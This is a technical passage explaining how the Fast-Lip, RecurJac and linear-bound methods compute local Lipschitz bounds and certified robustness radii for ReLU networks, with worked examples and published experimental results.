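Fast-Lip's upper limit of 4 uses t = 0 in the first bracket and t = 1 in the second. t can't take both values at once, and the true maximum is 3, at t = 1 and d = 0. Starting at the input gives the same entry in the form (1 + d) + 2t(1 − d), where t appears once but d appears twice. The upper limit is again 4, this time using d = 1 in the first bracket and d = 0 in the second.

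With a single hidden layer, each derivative occurs only once in each Jacobian entry, so there is no dependency problem. With more layers, a calculation that works backward from the output repeats the derivatives of every hidden layer except the first. Each undecided neuron affects the intervals of all the neurons one layer back, and the later sums treat those intervals as unrelated. This is one reason the method weakens with depth. Another, which Weng and colleagues point out, is that the last few layers of a deep network tend to have many undecided neurons.

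The example has no slack from loose pre-activation bounds or from impossible combinations of neuron states, since all four patterns occur.

### Comparison with norm-based bounds

Weng and colleagues also describe a bound for one hidden layer that uses norms instead of separate entries. It adds the norm of the Jacobian's fixed part, which comes from always-on neurons, to the norms of the rows that the undecided neurons would contribute if they were on. At radius 0.25, the example behaves like a network with one hidden layer. The fixed part is (1, −1), with norm 2, and the undecided neuron contributes (1, 1), also with norm 2, so this bound is 4, while Fast-Lip's is 3. By the triangle inequality, this bound is never smaller than Fast-Lip's, because it adds the sizes of all contributions, including those that Fast-Lip subtracts from each other.

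A similar argument shows that Fast-Lip is never worse than the product bound in the 1-norm or the ∞-norm. Let |W| be the matrix of absolute values of the entries of W. Each ReLU derivative is at most 1, so each layer multiplies the limits on the absolute values of the Jacobian's entries by at most |Wᵢ|, and the final limits are at most the entries of |Wₙ| ⋯ |W₁|. Wᵢ and |Wᵢ| have the same 1-norm and the same ∞-norm, so in either norm, the norm of this product is at most the product of the norms of the original matrices.

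On Shi and colleagues' synthetic network, however, the product bound was smaller than the interval bound at radius 0.2. A product of ∞-norms could not be that small, so the value they report is probably a product of 2-norms, converted the same way as the semidefinite bound.

The guarantee does not extend to the 2-norm, because taking the absolute values of a matrix's entries can increase its 2-norm, by a factor of up to 32 for a 1,024 × 1,024 matrix. In the example at radius 1, Fast-Lip's limits (4, 4) have a 2-norm of 5.66, while the product bound is 4.47.

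### From a bound to a certified radius

Weng and colleagues used Fast-Lip to certify classifiers, and reported radii instead of Lipschitz constants. As in the first section, the certified radius is the smaller of the ball's own radius and the score difference at its centre divided by the Lipschitz bound. A larger ball raises the first number but can lower the second, so the method searches for the ball that gives the largest certified radius.

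Suppose the example's output is such a score difference, so the answer is safe as long as the output is positive. At the origin the output is 3. The ball of radius 1 has bound 8 and certifies a radius of 3/8 = 0.375. The ball of radius 0.25 has bound 3, but it certifies only 0.25 because the bound holds only inside the ball. The best ball has radius 0.5, the largest at which the second neuron of layer 2 is always off. Its bound is still 3, so it certifies its full radius of 0.5, twice the 3/12 = 0.25 that the product bound gives.

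The output does not reach 0 until the input has moved by 1.5, to (−1.5, 1.5). Even the exact local constants would certify no more than 0.5, because the constant is 6 for every ball of radius greater than 0.5. The output changes at that rate only at inputs where it is high, and it falls at a rate of only 2 on the way to (−1.5, 1.5). A gap between the certified radius and the true one can therefore remain even when the Lipschitz constant is exact.

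### Experiments

Weng and colleagues tested Fast-Lip on fully connected ReLU networks for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and CIFAR, a dataset of small colour photographs. For each network they took 100 random test images, chose a random wrong class for each, and ran a search of at most 15 steps for the largest radius they could certify. The table gives the average radii and, for the ∞-norm, the running time per image on one processor core. An n-layer network has n − 1 hidden layers.

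| Network, neurons per hidden layer | Fast-Lip, ∞-norm | Product bound, ∞-norm | Fast-Lip, 2-norm | Product bound, 2-norm | Fast-Lip time, ∞-norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 layers, 1,024 | 0.02512 | 0.00263 | 0.59033 | 0.40201 | 0.22 s |
| MNIST, 3 layers, 1,024 | 0.01236 | 0.00007 | 0.26980 | 0.10233 | 1.11 s |
| MNIST, 4 layers, 1,024 | 0.00264 | 0.00001 | 0.06487 | 0.17734 | 3.08 s |
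| CIFAR, 5 layers, 2,048 | 0.00030 | 0.00000 | 0.01417 | 0.00333 | 78.1 s |
| CIFAR, 6 layers, 2,048 | 0.00007 | 0.00000 | 0.00331 | 0.01079 | 119 s |
| CIFAR, 7 layers, 1,024 | 0.00008 | 0.00000 | 0.00407 | 0.00029 | 29.2 s |

In the ∞-norm, Fast-Lip certifies a radius about 10 times as large as the product bound does for two-layer networks, and more than 100 times as large for three- and four-layer networks. In the 2-norm, the product bound certifies a larger radius than Fast-Lip on the 4-layer MNIST network and the 6-layer CIFAR network. The product bound also takes almost no time per image, because it doesn't depend on the image and only has to be computed once.

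Fast-Lip's radius shrinks quickly with depth, but the networks do not become easier to fool at the same rate. The smallest changes an attack algorithm found that produced the chosen wrong answer averaged 0.129, 0.148 and 0.130 in the ∞-norm for the three MNIST networks. Fast-Lip's radius is about a fifth of the corresponding average at two layers and about a fiftieth at four. Fast-Lin, which bounds the score difference directly, certified a larger radius than Fast-Lip in both norms on every network in the table.

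Fast-Lip does best in the 1-norm on shallow networks. On the 2-layer MNIST network, it certified an average radius of 5.10, compared with 4.47 for a linear programming method that takes more compute. Both main sources of slack are absent in this case. With one output, the 1-norm bound depends only on the largest entry, so it does not matter that different entries use different neuron states. A single hidden layer also has no dependency problem.

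For networks with only 20 neurons per hidden layer, Weng and colleagues could compare the certified radii with exact ones from Reluplex, a solver that searches the possible neuron states. In the ∞-norm, Fast-Lip certified a radius of 0.0270 at two layers, where the exact radius was 0.0777, and 0.0142 at three layers, where the exact radius was 0.0682. Fast-Lip took about 5 milliseconds per image at either depth, while Reluplex took 38 seconds at two layers and 11.6 hours at three.

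Training can change these radii more than the choice of method does. Adversarial training, which trains a network on images altered to mislead it, raised Fast-Lip's average ∞-norm radius on the 3-layer MNIST network from 0.012 to 0.116, while test accuracy fell from 98.5 to 97.3 percent. A certified radius depends on both the score difference and the Lipschitz bound, so this result does not show how much of the increase came from a smaller Lipschitz constant.

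Jordan and Dimakis measured how far Fast-Lip's bound exceeds the exact local Lipschitz constant. On networks with three hidden layers of 20 neurons, trained to distinguish the digits 1 and 7, the bound over balls of radius 0.1 was on average 63 percent too high. It took 2 milliseconds to compute, compared with 69 seconds for the exact constant. A product bound converted from the 2-norm was 213 percent too high. On networks with 10 inputs trained on synthetic data, Fast-Lip's bound over the whole unit cube was 388 percent too high, and the product bound was 997 percent too high.

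### The interval product in later methods

Later methods keep the interval product where speed matters more than tightness. Jordan and Dimakis use it to bound the variables in their exact search before searching. LipBaB uses it to bound each case in branch and bound. *ExLipBaB* (2026) does the same and extends the approach to other piecewise linear activations. It multiplies ordinary matrices up to the first layer with an undecided neuron and uses intervals only from there, so the fixed early layers do not loosen the bound.

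For smooth activations, *Certified and accurate computation of function space norms of deep neural networks* (2026) multiplies intervals in the same way to get sound local Lipschitz bounds on any box. It also proves that the enclosure for a box contains the enclosure for any smaller box inside it, so splitting a region into smaller boxes never makes the bounds worse. RecurJac reduces the dependency problem without splitting the region, by using entries whose signs are already known.

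## RecurJac: using known signs to remove uncertainty

Fast-Lip treats intervals that depend on the same neurons as unrelated, which loosens its bounds on the Jacobian. RecurJac, which Zhang and colleagues published later in 2018, avoids some of this looseness. Suppose one term of a Jacobian entry is y·d·w, where w is a weight, d is a ReLU's derivative, and y is a derivative from the later layers. If y is never negative and w is positive, the term is largest at d = 1, whatever the value of y. RecurJac can therefore set d to 1 and keep y as a formula instead of replacing it with an interval. When several of these formulas contain the same neuron, its contributions can still cancel.

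### Splitting each sum by sign

Take a network with one output, and let Yᵢ be the row of derivatives of the output with respect to hᵢ₋₁, the values that enter layer i. Then Yₙ = Wₙ, Y₁ is the Jacobian, and

Yᵢ = Yᵢ₊₁ Dᵢ Wᵢ.

RecurJac bounds these rows in order from Yₙ back to Y₁ and stores the limits. Entry k of Yᵢ is a sum over the neurons r of layer i,

Σᵣ yᵣ dᵣ wᵣₖ,

where yᵣ is an entry of Yᵢ₊₁, dᵣ is the activation derivative of neuron r, and wᵣₖ is an entry of Wᵢ. The pre-activation bounds give dᵣ a range [α, β], and the stored limits give yᵣ a range [a, b].

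If a < 0 < b, the sign of yᵣ is unknown, and RecurJac uses an interval for the term. Since dᵣ is never negative, both extremes occur at dᵣ = β. The lower bound is βa·wᵣₖ and the upper bound is βb·wᵣₖ, or the reverse if the weight is negative. For a ReLU network, Fast-Lip gives the same interval.

If a ≥ 0 or b ≤ 0, the sign of yᵣ is known, and so is the sign of yᵣwᵣₖ. RecurJac gets an upper limit by setting dᵣ to β where this product is positive and to α where it is negative, and a lower limit by doing the opposite. In both cases, yᵣ stays in the sum.

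### Merging two layers into one

Write cᵣₖ for the derivative chosen for neuron r in entry k. The terms with known signs then add up to at most Σᵣ yᵣcᵣₖwᵣₖ. Each yᵣ is itself a sum over the neurons s of the next layer, yᵣ = Σₛ y′ₛd′ₛvₛᵣ, where vₛᵣ is an entry of Wᵢ₊₁ and the primes mark quantities one layer further on. Substituting this and changing the order of summation gives

Σₛ y′ₛ d′ₛ ŵₛₖ, where ŵₛₖ = Σᵣ vₛᵣ cᵣₖ wᵣₖ.

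This has the same form as the original sum, but a single layer with weights ŵ replaces layers i and i + 1, so the problem is now to bound the Jacobian of a network with one fewer layer. RecurJac splits the new sum by the signs of the y′ₛ, for which it already has limits, and continues until it reaches the last hidden layer. There the y values are the output weights, so every sign is known and choosing each derivative by sign leaves a plain number. Adding the interval parts from all the steps gives the limit on the entry.

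The upper and lower limits need separate merged weights because they use opposite choices of derivative. RecurJac runs once for each output, since the signs can differ between outputs.

Zhang and colleagues note that merging always bounds the known-sign terms at least as tightly as intervals do. The bounds can be tighter because positive and negative contributions cancel in the sum inside ŵₛₖ before the sum is multiplied by the uncertain derivative d′ₛ.

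The split depends only on the sign of yᵣ. An always-on ReLU neuron has derivative 1, so its term could be merged whatever the sign of yᵣ, but the published recursion still uses an interval for that term when the sign is unknown.

### Backward and forward versions

The recursion above starts at the output. Zhang and colleagues also describe a forward version that starts at the input by applying the same algorithm to the transposed Jacobian. In the example network at radius 1, only the forward version improves the limits on the entries.

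RecurJac starts at the output and bounds the derivatives with respect to the two neurons of layer 1 by [−1, 1] and [1, 3], as Fast-Lip did. Only the second has a known sign. Merging the second neuron's weights gives 1 + 2t for the input x₁, where t is the derivative of the undecided neuron in layer 2. This lies in [1, 3], and adding the interval [−1, 1] from the first neuron gives [0, 4]. For x₂ the result is [−4, 0]. Both intervals are the same as Fast-Lip's, because merging a single neuron leaves no terms to cancel.

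Starting at the input, the derivatives of s₁ and s₂ with respect to x₁ lie in [1, 2] and [0, 1], so both signs are known. The output weights are positive, so the upper limit uses t = 1. The last two layers then merge into one with weights

(1, 2)W₂ = (−1, 3).

The entry is now at most 3 − d, where d is the derivative of the undecided neuron in layer 1. Since d is at least 0, the upper limit is 3, compared with Fast-Lip's 4. For the lower limit, t = 0 gives merged weights (1, 1) and the expression d + 1, so the limit is 1.

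The same steps for x₂ give [−4, 0]. Both ranges are now exact, and the resulting ∞-norm bound is 3 + 4 = 7. Fast-Lip gives 9 in the same order.

### The extra step for the infinity norm

Even exact limits on the entries give 7 at radius 1, while the true constant is 6, because the two entries reach their extremes at different points. Zhang and colleagues reduce this loss with an additional step for the ∞-norm. For a network with one output, this norm is the sum of the absolute values of the Jacobian's entries. An entry that is never negative equals its absolute value, and an entry that is never positive equals minus its absolute value. The sum therefore becomes

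Σ |Jₖ| over entries of unknown sign + Σ Jₖ over nonnegative entries − Σ Jₖ over nonpositive entries.

For the first part, RecurJac uses the largest absolute value that the limits allow. It bounds the other two parts jointly, since together they form a linear combination of Jacobian entries. RecurJac adds the columns of W₁ for the nonnegative entries and subtracts the columns for the nonpositive ones, which gives a single column ŵ. The signed sum equals Y₂D₁ŵ, and running the recursion once more with ŵ in place of W₁ gives its upper limit. With several outputs, RecurJac repeats the step for each row and keeps the largest result.

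In the example, the limits [0, 4] and [−4, 0] from the backward version are enough to settle both signs. The columns of W₁ are (1, 1) and (1, −1), written from top to bottom, so

ŵ = (1, 1) − (1, −1) = (0, 2).

The zero removes the undecided neuron of layer 1. The other neuron in that layer is always on, and merging its weight into W₂ gives (2, 2). The signed sum is therefore 2 + 4t, which is at most 6. This bound equals the exact Lipschitz constant.

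Geometrically, the signed sum is the rate at which the output changes when x₁ rises and x₂ falls at the same speed. Since r₁ = x₁ + x₂ stays constant along that direction, the rate doesn't depend on whether the first neuron is on or off. If all signs are known, the same direction is steepest everywhere in the region, and RecurJac only has to bound the derivative along it.

| Bound in the ∞-norm | Radius 0.25 | Radius 1 |
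|---|---|---|
| Fast-Lip from the output | 3 | 8 |
| RecurJac from the output, entries only | 3 | 8 |
| RecurJac from the input, entries only | 3 | 7 |
| Exact limits on each entry | 3 | 7 |
| RecurJac from the output, with the extra step | 2 | 6 |
| Exact constant | 2 | 6 |

The signs make the exact problem hard. Zhang and colleagues cite a result by Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang that maximizing this sum of absolute values is NP-complete even for a ReLU network with one hidden layer. For such a network, fixing all the signs leaves only one choice per neuron, and each choice can be made separately.

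The step does not apply to the 2-norm, because the 2-norm is not a signed sum of entries. RecurJac's 2-norm bound therefore stays above the product bound in the example at radius 1.

### Activations and max-pooling

RecurJac requires an activation function that is continuous and differentiable almost everywhere, with a derivative between 0 and some constant. Zhang and colleagues list ReLU, leaky ReLU, hard sigmoid, exponential linear units, sigmoid, tanh and arctan as examples. Requiring a nonnegative derivative simplifies the interval step, because β alone then determines both ends of the interval. GELU, which is common in transformers, does not qualify because its derivative is slightly negative for some inputs. For such functions, the interval step would also have to compare products with α. Merging would still work with negative derivatives, since the largest d still gives the largest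 term when yw is positive.

Average pooling and batch normalization in a trained network are linear operations, like convolution, so the recursion covers them without changes. Max-pooling, which outputs the largest of several neurons, does not act on each neuron separately. Zhang and colleagues rewrite it with ReLUs as

max(a, b) = σ(a − b) + σ(b) − σ(−b).

The last two terms add up to b, and the first adds a − b when a is larger. For a 2 × 2 window, the formula first gives the larger value in each of two pairs and then the larger of those two. A window of m values needs about log₂ m extra layers.

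This rewriting can loosen the bound. The expression σ(b) − σ(−b) always has slope 1, but if b can take either sign, each ReLU's derivative range is 0 to 1, and combining the two ranges allows any slope from 0 to 2. This doesn't happen when max-pooling follows a ReLU layer and the pre-activation bounds show that b is never negative.

### Cost

To bound one row Yᵢ, RecurJac uses all the later layers, while Fast-Lip needs only the limits for the next one. Zhang and colleagues state that this increases the computation by at most a factor equal to the network's depth. That factor can hold only for the whole computation, including the pre-activation bounds, because with one output and layers of 1,024 neurons, a RecurJac merge multiplies two whole matrices and takes about a billion multiplications, compared with about a million for a Fast-Lip step. Both methods can compute the pre-activation bounds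 with linear bound propagation, which also multiplies whole matrices.

The published pseudocode computes both an upper and a lower limit in every call, but each recursive call needs only one of them. Following the pseudocode literally would double the number of calls at every layer. An implementation that computes only the limit the caller needs performs one merge per layer.

Zhang and colleagues timed the methods on one processor core with a 10-layer ReLU network for CIFAR images, whose hidden layers shrink from 2,048 neurons to 128. The backward version took 10.5 seconds to compute one local Lipschitz bound, and Fast-Lip took 2.4 seconds. (The paper prints "FastLin" beside the 2.4-second time, presumably by mistake, since Fast-Lin does not compute Lipschitz constants.) The forward version took an hour because it needs a separate run for each of the 3,072 inputs. A variant that starts its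 intermediate bounds after the first layer uses less memory but took 5 hours.

### Lipschitz bounds on trained networks

Zhang and colleagues compared RecurJac with Fast-Lip, which they extended to leaky ReLUs, on three networks: a 10-layer leaky ReLU network and a 7-layer ReLU network for MNIST digits, and the 10-layer CIFAR network. Over small balls, RecurJac's bounds were up to two orders of magnitude lower.

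*RecurJac and CROWN*, the reference code for both methods, includes a sample run on the 7-layer network. RecurJac's bound rises from 172 at radius 0 to 2,157 at radius 0.018, then jumps to 368,216 at radius 0.026. The run does not show how much of this jump is a rise in the true Lipschitz constant and how much is looseness in the bound. The bound levels off at about 2.03 million, roughly a tenth of the product bound.

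### Integrating the bound over growing radii

Certifying a radius only requires bounding how far the output can move from its value at the centre of the ball. A local Lipschitz constant bounds the change between any two points in the ball, which is more than necessary. It also applies the steepest slope anywhere in the ball to the whole path from the centre, even though the start of the path lies in smaller balls where the constant may be lower.

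Zhang and colleagues use those smaller constants. Let L(t) be the local Lipschitz constant over the ball of radius t around x₀. For every x within distance R of x₀,

‖f(x) − f(x₀)‖ ≤ ∫ L(t) dt, for t from 0 to R, ≤ R·L(R).

To prove the first inequality, we cut the segment from x₀ to x into m equal pieces. Each has length at most R/m, and piece i lies inside the ball of radius tᵢ = iR/m. The output therefore changes by at most L(tᵢ)R/m along that piece. Adding these bounds and letting m go to infinity gives the integral. The second inequality holds because L(t) never decreases as t grows.

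The finite sum is a sound bound for any number of pieces, because each term uses a ball that contains the whole piece. The sum remains sound if upper bounds replace the exact constants L(tᵢ). More pieces usually tighten the result, but each one requires another Lipschitz bound.

Suppose again that the output in the example is a score difference, which is 3 at the origin. RecurJac's bound is 2 up to radius 0.5 and 6 just beyond it. Using a single bound for the whole ball certifies a radius of at most 0.5. If we instead integrate the bound along the path, the first 0.5 of the path can lower the output by at most 1, which leaves 2. At a rate of 6, the output takes at least another 1/3 to fall to zero, so the certified radius is about 0.83.

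The integral also helps Fast-Lip, whose bounds of 3 and 8 give a radius of 0.5 + 1.5/8, or about 0.69. RecurJac's constants are exact here, so a better Lipschitz bound could not close the remaining gap between 0.83 and the true radius of 1.5.

### Certified radii

Zhang and colleagues used the integral with 30 pieces to certify 3- and 4-layer MNIST networks with 1,024 neurons per layer. Some had ordinary training and others had adversarial training against pixel changes of up to 0.3. The wrong class was the runner-up, a random class or the class the network scored lowest. The table gives average certified radii in the ∞-norm over 100 images, with RecurJac's radius first and Fast-Lip's second.

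| Network and training | Runner-up class | Random class | Least likely class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 layers, ordinary | 0.02256 / 0.01802 | 0.02870 / 0.02374 | 0.03205 / 0.02720 |
| 3 layers, adversarial | 0.11573 / 0.09639 | 0.13753 / 0.11753 | 0.16153 / 0.14067 |
| 4 layers, ordinary | 0.02104 / 0.01602 | 0.02399 / 0.01882 | 0.02519 / 0.02018 |
| 4 layers, adversarial | 0.07350 / 0.04232 | 0.08603 / 0.05267 | 0.09863 / 0.06417 |

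RecurJac's certified radii are 15 to 25 percent larger than Fast-Lip's on the 3-layer networks. On the 4-layer networks, they are 25 to 31 percent larger with ordinary training and 54 to 74 percent larger with adversarial training. These gains are far smaller than the hundredfold differences between Lipschitz bounds, but those differences came from deeper networks. The gain can also be limited when the bound rises steeply with the radius, because even a much lower bound beyond that rise extends the certified radius only a little. The comparison does not include methods such as CROWN, which bound the score difference directly.

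Fast-Lip's radii in this table can differ greatly from those that Weng and colleagues reported in the original Fast-Lip paper, so the two sets should not be mixed. For a 4-layer network with ordinary training and the runner-up class, the original paper gives 0.00087, while the RecurJac paper gives 0.01602 for the same method. Comparing RecurJac's 0.02104 with the older figure would make the improvement look 24-fold instead of 31 percent. For the adversarially trained networks, the two papers' Fast-Lip figures differ by at most 7 percent.

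The RecurJac paper does not explain the discrepancy. *RecurJac and CROWN* includes fixes and improvements to the earlier Fast-Lip code and can combine Fast-Lip with CROWN's pre-activation bounds and with the integral. Any of these changes could have raised the radii.

RecurJac still uses intervals wherever a sign is unknown, which can make the bound much looser in deep networks. On an 8-layer network with 32 neurons per layer, Shi and colleagues obtained a bound of 195 with RecurJac and 36 with linear bounds in place of those intervals.

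## Linear bounds on the derivative computation

RecurJac replaces a term of unknown sign with an interval, whereas Shi and colleagues bound it with two sloped lines. The term then remains a function of the derivatives in later layers, so its contributions can still cancel. This method applies linear bound propagation, which CROWN uses on pre-activations, to the chain rule.

### A second graph for the chain rule

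A computation graph breaks a function into elementary steps, with a node for each step and edges that carry results from one step to the next. The graph of a feedforward network runs from the input x through z₁, h₁, z₂ and so on to the output. Shi and colleagues attach a second graph to it, which computes the norm of the Jacobian. As in the RecurJac section, let Yᵢ be the row of derivatives of one output with respect to hᵢ₋₁. The second graph starts from Yₙ, which is a row of Wₙ, and alternates two steps:

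Vᵢ = Yᵢ₊₁Dᵢ,  Yᵢ = VᵢWᵢ.

The backward graph ends with Y₁, which is the Jacobian, followed by a node that takes its norm. Software that computes gradients traverses the network in the same way. Edges from the pre-activations zᵢ to the derivatives Dᵢ connect the forward graph to the backward graph.

The method bounds the quantities in the joined graph in this order:

1. It bounds the pre-activations, which give each activation derivative its range.
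2. It bounds the entries of Yₙ₋₁, then Yₙ₋₂, and so on down to Y₁. Each row needs its own pass, because its lines depend on the limits already found for the later layers.
3. It bounds the norm in a final pass.

Each pass substitutes backward through the second graph, which runs from the network's output to its input. The substitution therefore moves toward the network's output, from Y₁ to Y₂ and finally to Yₙ. The entries of Yₙ are known weights, so the pass ends with a number rather than a function of x. The input region affects the result only through the pre-activation bounds.

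Multiplication by a weight matrix and convolution are both linear, so neither needs relaxation. The method can therefore use existing code that propagates bounds through convolutional layers, whereas the original RecurJac code requires the user to convert these layers into much larger fully connected ones. The only nonlinear steps in the second graph are the absolute values in the norm and the products in Vᵢ.

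### The absolute values in the norm

For one output, the ∞-norm of the Jacobian is the sum of the absolute values of its entries. Suppose an earlier pass has shown that an entry y lies in [a, b], with a < b. The graph of |y| is V-shaped, so between a and b it lies on or below the straight line that joins its endpoints:

|y| ≤ |a| + m(y − a), where m = (|b| − |a|)/(b − a).

If a ≥ 0, the slope m is 1 and the bound is y. If b ≤ 0, m is −1 and the bound is −y. Both bounds are exact and reproduce RecurJac's extra step for the ∞-norm.

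The two methods differ when the sign is unknown. RecurJac then uses the larger of |a| and |b|, a line of slope zero. On [−1, 1.5], for instance, RecurJac's bound is 1.5 everywhere, while the sloped line rises from 1 to 1.5. (A figure caption in the paper gives this line a slope of 1/3, but the paper's formula gives 0.2.)

The slope lets entries of unknown sign cancel. Take the network

f(x) = σ(−x₁ + 2x₂ + 4) + σ(3x₁ − 3x₂)

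over the ball of radius 1 around the origin. The first neuron is always on and the second is undecided. With t for the second neuron's derivative, the Jacobian is (−1 + 3t, 2 − 3t), and both entries have range [−1, 2]. RecurJac adds their largest absolute values and gets 2 + 2 = 4. The sloped line gives |y| ≤ 1 + (y + 1)/3 for each entry. The two entries always add up to 1, so the sum of their absolute values is at most 2 + (1 + 2)/3 = 3, which is the exact constant.

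With several outputs, the method treats each row separately, as RecurJac does.

### The product with an undecided derivative

Let y be an entry of Yᵢ₊₁ with limits [a, b], and let d be the derivative of the ReLU that y passes through. For a fixed neuron, the product yd is either y or 0, and both are already linear in y.

If the neuron is undecided, d can be anything from 0 to 1, so yd can be anything between 0 and y. Hence

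min(y, 0) ≤ yd ≤ max(y, 0).

For every y, the product reaches one of these limits at d = 0 and the other at d = 1, so no bounds that depend only on y could be tighter. The upper limit is σ(y), where σ is the ReLU function, and the lower limit is −σ(−y).

When the sign of y is known, the envelope consists of straight lines. It is 0 ≤ yd ≤ y if a ≥ 0, and y ≤ yd ≤ 0 if b ≤ 0. When a < 0 < b, both limits bend at zero, and linear bound propagation needs a straight line on each side. The upper limit is convex, so the chord between its endpoints (a, 0) and (b, b) lies above it. The lower limit is concave, so the chord between (a, a) and (b, 0) lies below it. This gives

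a(b − y)/(b − a) ≤ yd ≤ b(y − a)/(b − a).

Shi and colleagues prove that these are the tightest linear bounds in y. Any other valid upper line lies strictly above theirs at every point between a and b, and any other valid lower line lies strictly below.

A valid upper line must be at least 0 at y = a, because d could be 0 there, and at least b at y = b, because d could be 1. The chord has exactly these values at the two ends. Any other valid line is higher at one end or both, and therefore everywhere in between. The same argument with the signs reversed covers the lower line.

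The product therefore leaves no slope to choose, unlike CROWN's lower line for an undecided ReLU.

The area between the upper and lower bounds measures how much tighter the sloped lines are than constant bounds. Constant bounds a and b enclose an area of (b − a)², the sloped lines enclose half of that, and the exact envelope encloses (a² + b²)/2. For y in [−1, 1], the three areas are 4, 2 and 1.

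### Constant bounds give back RecurJac

Replacing the sloped lines with the constants a ≤ yd ≤ b gives RecurJac's interval step. A constant has slope zero, so the backward pass adds a number and propagates nothing further for that term. Where the sign of y is known, the linear method uses the lines 0 and y, which sets d to 0 or 1 according to sign. It then multiplies the remaining coefficients by the next weight matrix, as RecurJac does when it merges two layers.

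Shi and colleagues prove the equivalence by induction, starting at the output layer. If both methods use the same derivative ranges and the linear method uses constants wherever a sign is unknown, the two methods compute the same bounds for every entry of every Yᵢ.

To match RecurJac exactly, the linear method must use constants even for always-on neurons when the sign of y is unknown. Changing one bias in the example network shows the cost. If the first neuron of layer 1 has bias 2 instead of 0, its pre-activation at radius 1 lies in [0, 4], so it is always on. Interval arithmetic puts s₂ in [−7, 1], which leaves the second neuron of layer 2 undecided. With t for that neuron's derivative, the first entry of the Jacobian is

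(1 − 2t) + (1 + 2t) = 2.

The linear method keeps both brackets as functions of t and gives 2. RecurJac replaces the first bracket with [−1, 1] because its sign is unknown, and gives [0, 4].

### The example at radius 1

With the original biases, let d and t again be the derivatives of the undecided neurons in layers 1 and 2. The output weights are (1, 2), so

V₂ = (1, 2t) and Y₂ = V₂W₂ = (1 − 2t, 1 + 2t).

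The entries of Y₂ have ranges [−1, 1] and [1, 3]. The second entry passes through an always-on neuron and does not change. The first, y = 1 − 2t, has unknown sign and meets the undecided derivative d. With a = −1 and b = 1, the lines are

0.5y − 0.5 ≤ yd ≤ 0.5y + 0.5.

RecurJac uses −1 ≤ yd ≤ 1 here. The first entry of the Jacobian is yd + (1 + 2t), and the upper line gives

yd + (1 + 2t) ≤ 0.5(1 − 2t) + 0.5 + (1 + 2t) = 2 + t ≤ 3.

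Part of the 2t in the second bracket cancels against the −t that the sloped line passes on. With the constant bound 1 in place of the line, nothing cancels and the limit is 4. From below, the lower line gives

yd + (1 + 2t) ≥ 0.5(1 − 2t) − 0.5 + (1 + 2t) = 1 + t ≥ 1.

The range tightens from RecurJac's [0, 4] to [1, 3], which is exact. The same lines bound the second entry, yd − (1 + 2t), between −1 − 3t and −3t, so its range is [−4, 0], which is also exact.

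Both signs are now known, so the lines for the absolute values have slopes 1 and −1, and the norm is the first entry minus the second. The term yd appears in both entries and cancels, leaving 2(1 + 2t), which is at most 6, the exact constant. At radius 0.25, the same calculation has t = 0 and gives 2, which is also exact.

### Why the best lines may not give a smaller bound

The optimality theorem concerns one neuron and one given interval for y, but the final bound also depends on which neurons are undecided, which signs are unknown and how the terms combine later. In the example, RecurJac's extra step also gives 6 at radius 1, despite the looser range for the first entry. In a network with one hidden layer, every y is an output weight with a known sign, so the sloped lines for products are never used.

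Even with better lines, the linear method can give a looser bound than RecurJac if it starts from wider derivative ranges. In the variant of the example with first bias 2, both neurons of layer 1 are always on, so s₂ = −2x₂ − 3, which is at most −1 over the ball. Linear pre-activation bounds give this upper bound, so the second neuron of layer 2 is known to be always off. RecurJac with these bounds returns 2, the exact constant. The linear method with interval pre-activation bounds must still allow t = 1, and returns 6.

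If both methods use the same derivative ranges and start at the output, the sloped lines cannot give a larger bound than the constants. The upper line equals b at y = b, so replacing y with its stored limit b would give RecurJac's constant. The linear method instead keeps substituting, which lets contributions from different neurons cancel before it chooses the next lines. Bounding a sum jointly in this way never gives a larger result than adding separate bounds for its terms.

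One published result is therefore puzzling. On a network of depth 2 with 32 neurons per hidden layer, Shi and colleagues report a Lipschitz bound of 15.45 for RecurJac and 16.00 for their own method without branch and bound. The exact constant is 15.42, which their method reaches once branch and bound splits undecided neurons into cases. They do not explain why RecurJac's bound is tighter. If depth counts weight matrices, as the paper's layer counts do, the network has only one hidden layer and both methods bound every product in the same way, so the gap must come from some other difference between the two programs.

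### Other activations

For an activation whose derivative d lies in [α, β] over the region, the envelope becomes

min(αy, βy) ≤ yd ≤ max(αy, βy).

Each limit is two straight pieces that meet at zero, like a leaky ReLU. The upper limit is still convex and the lower one concave, so chords again give the tightest linear bounds when the sign of y is unknown. The upper chord joins (a, αa) to (b, βb), and the lower chord joins (a, βa) to (b, αb). Setting α = 0 and β = 1 gives the ReLU formulas.

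The gap between the chords is (β − α)|a| at the left end and (β − α)b at the right end. It is proportional to the width of the derivative range and vanishes when the range is a single number. For smooth activations, this range narrows as the input region shrinks, so the relaxation becomes more accurate.

The formula also holds when α is negative, so it covers GELU, which RecurJac's published recursion excludes. The derivative of GELU ranges from about −0.13 to 1.13. For y in [−1, 1], the upper chord is therefore the line 0.5y + 0.63, which rises from 0.13 at y = −1 to 1.13 at y = 1.

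### What the derivative ranges leave out

All these relaxations let d take any value in its range, independently of every other derivative, although in the network all the derivatives depend on the same input. The input region determines each range through the pre-activation bounds, but the second graph does not represent which inputs produce which derivatives.

The loss can be large even with a single input. Take the function

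f(x) = σ(x − 0.5) − σ(−x − 0.5)

on [−1, 1], which is zero between −0.5 and 0.5 and has slope 1 outside. Its derivative is d₁ + d₂, where d₁ is 1 only for x > 0.5 and d₂ is 1 only for x < −0.5. The two neurons are never on together, so the true Lipschitz constant is 1. Both are undecided over the interval, though, and the ranges alone allow 1 + 1 = 2.

Smooth activations have the same problem. The derivative of tanh(x + 1) + tanh(x − 1) never exceeds 1.08 on [−1, 1], but adding the ranges of its two terms gives an upper bound of 2, because each term reaches 1 somewhere in the interval.

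A relaxation that keeps d as a variable could recover some of this. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, describe the general linear bounds for a product of two variables, called McCormick bounds. For y in [a, b] and d in [0, 1], the two upper bounds are

yd ≤ bd and yd ≤ y + ad − a.

Any weighted average of the two McCormick bounds is also valid. Using only the first bound and replacing d with its largest value gives the constant b, as in RecurJac. The weights that cancel the terms in d are −a/(b − a) for the first bound and b/(b − a) for the second, and they give b(y − a)/(b − a), the upper line of Shi and colleagues.

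Keeping d in the formula helps only if something links it to the input. For an undecided ReLU with pre-activation z in [l, u], one valid line is d ≤ 1 + z/|l|. In the first example above, both neurons have l = −1.5, so

d₁ ≤ (1 + x)/1.5 and d₂ ≤ (1 − x)/1.5.

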